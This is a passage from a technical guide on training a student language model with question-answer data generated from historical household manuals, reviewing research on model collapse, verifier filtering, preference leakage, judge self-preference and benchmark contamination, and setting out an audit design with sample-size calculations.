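| Gerstgrasser and colleagues (proof) | All kept | Random noise | Error stays bounded |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Kept as a fixed share | A fixed mismatch | Error stops falling |

Papers also disagree about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some refer to rising error, others to the loss of variety or rare content, and one to a change in how much extra data helps. In an earlier version of the OPT experiment, they note, perplexity levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's, but later generations wrote text that the original model would never produce. This counts as collapse if the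 definition covers such text, but not if it requires error to grow without limit.

Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and colleagues including Kazdan argue that a catastrophic decline is unlikely when developers keep human data and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare content but can't say how much. That loss is the more relevant danger for the manuals, because a student model could lose the entries on mourning dress while its average score stays the same.

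### Mixing at realistic scale

In the largest controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web text with two kinds of model-written text. A 7B model rephrased web pages, either as clear prose or as questions and answers, and wrote "textbooks" from outlines based on web text.

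Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text. With one-third textbooks, a 1B model overtook the web-only model after about 20 billion tokens, but with two-thirds it stayed behind. A plausible reason for the difference is that a rephrased page keeps most of what a person wrote, so it differs less from human text.

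The 30% isn't a general rule. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the share of rephrased text from 10% to 90% and found gains at every level. The score was highest with 60 to 80% rephrased text, at 16.8 compared with a baseline of 13.8. Kang and colleagues measured how well their models predicted human text, which probably favours training on human text. The two studies also used different prompts and web data. Both found that some original web text was worth keeping.

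*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found little difference between further training on real web text, on question-and-answer versions of the same kind of text, and on both. An 8B model that had finished its main pretraining was trained on another 10 billion tokens in each case. Its average score rose from 0.373 to 0.440 with web text, 0.441 with question-and-answer text, and 0.439 with both.

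The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of model-written pretraining data, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased from the web. This is good evidence that training on one round of model output based on human documents is safe at scale. It provides little evidence about later rounds, and Kang and colleagues note that they did not study multiple generations.

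### Filtering by a verifier

A verifier is a person, program or model that decides which outputs the next model may train on. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested verifiers on two tasks, summarizing news and computing the eigenvalues of matrices. Training on unselected model output made performance worse on both, and even an imperfect verifier could prevent the decline. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a verifier can add information that the generating model lacks.

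Over many rounds, though, the verifier's errors come to dominate. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows for linear regression that retraining on filtered data helps at first but eventually pulls the model to the verifier's "knowledge center", meaning whatever the verifier treats as correct. In the paper's test with handwritten digits, the output was still clear after 40 filtered rounds, while retraining without filtering degraded it severely.

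*Mind the Gap* (2024) shows the same weakness in a language model. A 7B model was trained repeatedly on a selection of its own solutions to school mathematics problems. When the solutions were selected by checking them against the true answers, the model remained as likely as before to find a right solution in several attempts. When a 72B model selected them, that likelihood fell, because the smaller model settled on wrong answers that the larger one accepted.

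The amount of data per round also matters. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on a constant amount of filtered output improved and then declined, while increasing the amount each round gave steadier gains. The regression example suggests why. If each new set is twice as large as the last, the total noise is at most about twice the first model's error, even without the old data. Doubling the data reduces only random errors, since the verifier's mistakes remain the same proportion of the dataset.

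### When the student writes the questions

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using the student as the generator. One model reads a document and writes a question with an answer taken from the document, then tries to answer the question without seeing the document. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing questions it answers correctly about half the time, and for answering correctly. After 640 training steps with 20,000 documents, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 35.8% to 44.9%. This was better than training on questions from a fixed 32B model.

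Self-play without documents is less stable. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that when a 4B model was trained with R-Zero, a method in which a model invents its own problems, its mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A version that penalised repeated problems and skills was still improving in the fifth round, when it scored 52.6.

Generating questions from documents doesn't fully prevent repetition either. When *CasePlay* (2026) applied SPICE to medical case reports, the questions repeatedly covered the same few points of knowledge.

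The household procedure keeps training tied to human text more firmly than any of these. With verbatim passages and masked questions, a tenth student would learn to write from the same human text as the first. In SPIN, too, only the rejected answers change from round to round. But the household procedure needs to start each round from all 12,000 passages. If each round instead dropped 5% of the previous round's selection, only about 60% of the passages would remain after ten rounds.

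Rewritten answers lose details when each round rewrites the previous version instead of the original passage. If each rewrite preserves 98% of the details, about 82% survive ten rounds. Rewriting the original every time keeps the loss near 2%, provided the rewriter doesn't get worse.

The questions have no anchor unless the builder adds one. The first round's checks were hardest on search-box queries, keeping only 3,300 of 9,000. Suppose a second question-writer learns from the 15,000 surviving questions and reproduces their mixture, and that the checks remain equally strict with each form. The share of search-box queries would then change as follows:

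| Round | Only the latest questions kept | All questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 14% | 18% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% |
| 4 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% |

This decline is much faster than the shrinking of the normal distribution, because the checks push in the same direction every time. Keeping the old questions slows the decline but doesn't stop it, as Dohmatob and colleagues' fixed mismatch would suggest. Setting a quota for each form after the checks would stop it. Quotas can't cover every feature of a question, so the builder should also put the few hundred real queries back into the question-writer's training data each round.

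Training each new student from the same base model is also safer than training it from the previous student. *SIGMA* (2026) treats these as separate experiments because restarting from the base model keeps weight changes from accumulating, though the data can still drift.

### When trouble would show, and in what

In the first round the generator is a finished outside model, so collapse in this sense can't occur because no output feeds back into the model that produced it. The builder should start checking in the second round, when the student's questions first enter the data. By then, the share of search-box queries in the invented table has fallen by more than a third. Damage to the student's answers would probably appear later, if at all. R-Zero's scores fell after the third round, and the OPT model's sample was clearly broken by the fifth, but neither model had human answers to limit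 its drift.

Simple counts would change first: the share of questions in each form, the share that begin with the same three words, and the number of passages with at least one surviving question. *CasePlay* tracks a similar figure, the share of source documents that the questions have covered so far.

The builder can measure the student's loss on held-out passages, each preceded by a question written by a person, using the same questions every round. The loss on the rarest subjects needs to be reported separately, because the average can fall even when that loss rises. For example, if the loss falls by 0.02 nats per token on the nine-tenths of passages about common subjects and rises by 0.10 on the rest, the average still falls by 0.008.

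*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of split in a Llama model trained on an accumulating set of its own questions. On school mathematics, the model's estimated skill with money and data improved, while algebra and scheduling, where it was already weak, got worse. The estimates come from a statistical model of its right and wrong answers, and the paper's main example shows only selected skills. To counter the decline, the researchers generated new questions about the weak skills. When they combined this with a filter for questions of useful difficulty, a 4B model's average over four benchmarks rose from 71.1 to 72.9, compared with 71.9 after training on human data.

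A builder who sees the model getting worse on rare subjects can ask for more questions on them. If the loss on those subjects is still above its first-round level, and a second training run confirms this, the builder should return to the first round's questions and run no further rounds.

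## Measuring the trained model without contaminated tests or judges

The easiest way to test the trained student is to have a strong model judge its replies to 500 held-out generated questions. This could give the student too high a score, because both the questions and the judge may share quirks with the training data.

### Tests that the generator wrote

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model gains from writing its own test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each language tested, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. A separate scoring program then ranked the translations. On average, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, its advantage grew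 to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

The prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts were still recognisably similar. The researchers chose languages with little training text because the models translate major languages almost perfectly. The advantage could therefore be smaller for household questions in English. The manuals' student also didn't write the test, though it has trained on thousands of questions from the model that did.

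Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared generated questions with human ones, including real users' questions about company documents. Systems that search a set of documents before answering scored higher on questions GPT-4o had written from the documents than on the human questions, which were often vaguer. Different search settings ranked in similar orders on both kinds of question, but the language model that answered best often differed. Each ranking covered only four or five systems, so the evidence is limited. For the manuals, it suggests that generated questions may be adequate for tuning a setting but are risky for comparing students trained on different generators' questions.

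### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a student because of the data the student trained on. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other.

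Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to teacher $i$'s student. For two teachers $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is the average of this quantity and the same quantity with $i$ and $j$ swapped:

$$\frac{W(i,i) - \bar W_i}{\bar W_i}, \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2}$$

If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, the score would be 24%. The table lists the scores for Mistral students, with GPT and Gemini models as teachers and judges.

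| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage doesn't always occur. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers, the leakage score was −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. Where leakage did occur, it grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no threshold below which it vanished. The smallest students generally had the highest scores.

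Much of the effect seems to come from style. Rewriting the replies to remove their style lowered the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges did little better than chance at recognising their own students' replies, but a small classifier trained to tell three students' replies apart was correct 82.4% of the time.

The manuals' student should benefit less from leakage than the Mistral students did, because people wrote the answers it learns to reproduce. When Li, Sun and colleagues used the teachers only to choose between existing answers and trained the students with DPO, the score was 5.2%. For the manuals, DPO could even reverse the effect if the weak model comes from the judge's family, because it pushes the student away from prose like the judge's own, and the judge might then score the student too low. None of these experiments tests that case.

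### Judges that favour their own writing

A judge may favour its own family's answers even if no student has trained on them. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how different judges rate the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while judges from three other families gave them 54.4%. Across the four families, the advantage from having a judge of the same family ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

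Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to it, with each token about twice as probable on average. Controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. Answer order was a bigger problem, because swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of comparisons.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies of self-preference with a new control. When a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than its rival, the control replaced it with a similarly poor answer from another model, to compare how strongly the judge favoured each. Judges often chose the bad answer whichever model wrote it, probably because they were unsure which answer was right. This accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical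 significance. On AlpacaEval, for example, the measured self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 39.1% to 6.8%. The remaining bias is much smaller than the earlier studies reported, but it is still large enough to decide a close comparison between two students.

Hiding the models' names from the judge is sensible but may not remove its bias toward its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know who had made a selection, and labelling any selection as the judge's own raised its score. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias. The results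 probably differ because full answers have a style that can be familiar to the judge even without a label.

### Benchmark questions in new words

The builder may also run public benchmarks to check that the student hasn't lost general ability. The generator has probably seen many of these benchmarks and could paraphrase their questions. For the manuals, the most likely overlap is with a benchmark such as PIQA, which tests common sense about everyday physical tasks.

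In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B on reworded copies of the test questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its score rose from 54.8 to 85.9, about as high as GPT-4's, and a search for shared runs of words didn't detect the copies. The researchers contaminated that model on purpose, but they also found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, in a public dataset that GPT-3.5 had generated.

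Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found the same problem in newer data. They searched Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data for items that posed the same task as a benchmark question in different words. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one such near-duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a harder coding benchmark. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates.

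They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were near-duplicates of questions from one half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. After ten passes over the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half than models trained without the near-duplicates. On a set of logic puzzles, however, near-duplicates barely helped. The 5% share of near-duplicates was also an estimate based on coding data, because Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contained no near-duplicates of MuSR. Still, the student's score on the builder's 500 held-out questions may be inflated in the same way, because it has trained on thousands of other questions of the same kind.

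Some developers now look for reworded copies of benchmark questions. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a similarity search flagged suspicious training examples, and a model then compared each one with the benchmark question it resembled. This removed only about 0.09% of the training examples, but the removed examples matched 6.0% of the questions in the benchmarks checked. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a filter based on runs of eight tokens, which misses paraphrases and translations. Literal copies also remain a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models can write out questions and answers from a test after being shown a few other questions from it.

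The check in *MegaScience* (2025) suits the manuals because that project also made its questions from books. For each question, it finds the five most similar benchmark items and has a model compare each one with the question. With 15,000 questions, that means 75,000 short comparisons. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If the student improves on the first benchmark but not on the second, it may have learned the first test rather than the skill it is meant to measure.

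### Setting up the audit

An audit can show how much the choice of generator affects the student, but it has to begin before the generator writes any questions. In an invented example, the corpus comes from 60 manuals and the builder wants to compare two generators from unrelated families.

1. The builder sets aside six whole manuals. Setting aside random passages would be less safe, because one book often repeats its advice and compilers of household books copied from each other. A similarity search then finds passages in the other 54 manuals that closely match the six, and the builder drops those too.
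2. The builder collects 700 questions from people who haven't seen any generated ones. Asking in person, or through a household-history society, reduces the risk that a chatbot wrote them. The builder keeps 400 for testing and matches the other 300 to passages that answer them. None of the 400 may appear in the generator's prompt or serve as a template.
3. Student A trains on the first generator's questions and student B on the second's, with the same base model, passages, order and settings. Student C trains on the 300 human questions.
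4. Small versions of A and B train on generated questions for the same 300 passages as C. Without them, the builder couldn't tell whether C differed because people wrote its questions or because it had so few.

The builder should repeat each run at least three times, with newly generated questions for A and B. The repeats need little compute. Feuer and Hegde fine-tuned an 8B model on 250,000 conversations in about 5.5 hours on four H100 graphics cards, and at that rate 15,000 examples would take about 20 minutes. The first comparison should use students trained only with SFT. A later one can add DPO with identical rejected answers, which keeps any effect of the weak model separate from the effect of the questions.

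### What to compare

To test corpus knowledge, the builder picks the human test questions that the 54 training manuals answer and, before looking at any replies, writes down the facts a correct reply needs. The student's loss on the six held-out manuals shows whether it can apply the corpus's manner to unfamiliar passages. A test of later events such as History-Event wouldn't help, because the student's base model already contains knowledge of modern history.

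To compare style, the builder can use the kind of classifier that earlier tested the preference pairs for surface clues. The classifier is trained on A's and B's replies to half of the test questions, then predicts which model wrote each reply to the rest. If it is right about half the time, it has found no difference between the generators' effects on style. The builder should also check how often each student uses the manuals' voice when a question is short or misspelled.

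To test the student models' opinions, people write plain questions about paying social calls, servants and marriage, and a marker counts the replies that apologise for the old rule or describe it as a thing of the past. The models should also answer some questions on modern subjects, to check whether the manuals' opinions have spread to their answers on those subjects.

To test for unrelated preferences, the builder can ask the 50 questions about favourite animals from the subliminal learning experiments. Gisler and colleagues suggest directly testing the model that wrote the data, so both generators should answer the same questions. If A has moved towards the first generator's favourites and B towards the second's, the training questions may have passed something on, and SALVE could help describe it.

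The judge should come from a different model family than the generators, the student's base model and the weak models. For example, a GPT model could judge a Llama student if Claude and Gemini wrote the questions and Qwen wrote the rejected answers. The judge should see each pair of replies in both orders, without model names. To check for leakage, the two generators can also judge A against B. If the first generator gives A 58% of the wins and the GPT model gives it 50%, the difference roughly measures that generator's bias.

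Two people then compare 250 pairs of replies without knowing which student wrote which reply. They will often disagree; in the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs. Suppose the two people agree on a winner in 200 of the 250 pairs, with 100 wins for each student. If the judge wrongly picks A in 25 of B's wins and wrongly picks B in 12 of A's wins, its errors favour A by 13 percentage points.

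Li, Sun and colleagues applied this measure to GPT-4 judging its own students and found a bias of 17.8. With a revised prompt the bias was 18.3, but adjusting the scores with a separate held-out set lowered it to 7.3. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a regression that compares a judge with an independent one while allowing for one being simply stricter than the other.

### How many answers the audit needs

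Say 10% of student B's replies to etiquette questions apologise for the rule, and the builder wants to detect a rate of 15% in student A. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference. The number of independent answers needed from each student is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15 - 0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

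The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula is a special case of one for comparing models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 answers per student, and a rise from 10% to 20% about 200.

Asking 50 questions 14 times each gives 700 answers, but they aren't independent. A question about an unpopular rule may draw an apology nearly every time, and one about folding napkins almost never. If two answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$ and each question gets $m$ answers, the number of independent answers they are worth is

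$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.3, the 700 answers give as much information as about 143 independent answers. Asking each question 200 times gives 10,000 answers, equivalent to only about 165 independent ones. The extra answers measure the student's behaviour on those 50 questions more precisely but give no information about other questions. Questions that share a passage cause the same problem. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error).

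Comparing the students question by question recovers much of the lost precision. If both apologise often on the same questions, subtracting one student's rate from the other's largely cancels the effect of those questions. The table assumes 50 questions with 200 answers each, $\rho = 0.3$ and an average rate of 12.5%.

| Correlation between the two students' rates across questions | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
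|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 points |
| 0.5 | 7.3 points |
| 0.9 | 3.4 points |

Two students that differ only in their training questions will probably have highly correlated rates, so 50 questions might be enough to detect a 5-point rise. A pilot run can estimate the correlation.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that paired comparisons of real models behave similarly. On HumanEval's 164 questions, a difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing the results and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. When two models answer each question once, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of their difference is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. If all 400 human questions were suitable for the knowledge test and accuracy were near 50%, the standard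 error would be 2.5 points, and a gap of about 5 points would be significant.

Comparing three students with one another on four outcomes gives 12 comparisons. If the students didn't differ and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and then relaxing the limit for each larger p-value. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free program that applies this correction, handles grouped answers and calculates sample sizes. The paper reports that in a ranking of nine well-known models on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between neighbours weren't significant after correction, even though the test has 14,042 questions.

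These calculations cover chance variation in questions and answers, but not variation between training runs. If the three copies of student A differ from each other as much as they differ from student B, the builder can't attribute the difference between A and B to the generator.

### What to record for each item

The audit can show that A and B differ, but finding the cause requires a record of where each training example came from. The builder should save this record when creating the example, because model versions and prompts are hard to reconstruct later.

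| Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Book, edition, year, page and original text of the passage | Did a held-out or misdated book get into the training data? |
| Every change to the passage, and the program or model that made it | Did a strange phrase come from the author or from a repair? |
| Generator, exact version, date and sampling settings | Do the examples behind an odd habit come from one model? |
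| Full prompt, including any system prompt, template or persona | Did the instructions ask for the habit? |
| Each filter's score, with the judge's version and prompt | Did the filter favour one kind of question, and would another cut-off change the student? |
| Weak model, version and prompt for the rejected answer | Does the student avoid something because one weak model often wrote it? |
| Closest benchmark item and its similarity | Which benchmark scores need a second look? |
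| Training or test set, and the students that used the item | Had this student already seen the question? |

The builder should keep the same record for rejected items. Without those records, nobody could tell whether short questions are rare because the generator seldom wrote them or because a judge removed them.

Suppose student A apologises for the calling rule in 15% of its replies and student B in 10%, and the difference holds across all the runs. The builder might find in the records that 4,000 of A's questions came from an early prompt that asked for "a modern reader's question". The builder can have the first generator rewrite those questions with the later prompt, then train A again on the same passages. If the rate falls to about 10%, the early prompt was the likely cause. If it stays at 15%, the generator becomes the most likely cause, and the builder can replace all of its questions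 even if no reader can find anything wrong with them. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from may still work against traits that filters can't detect in the text.
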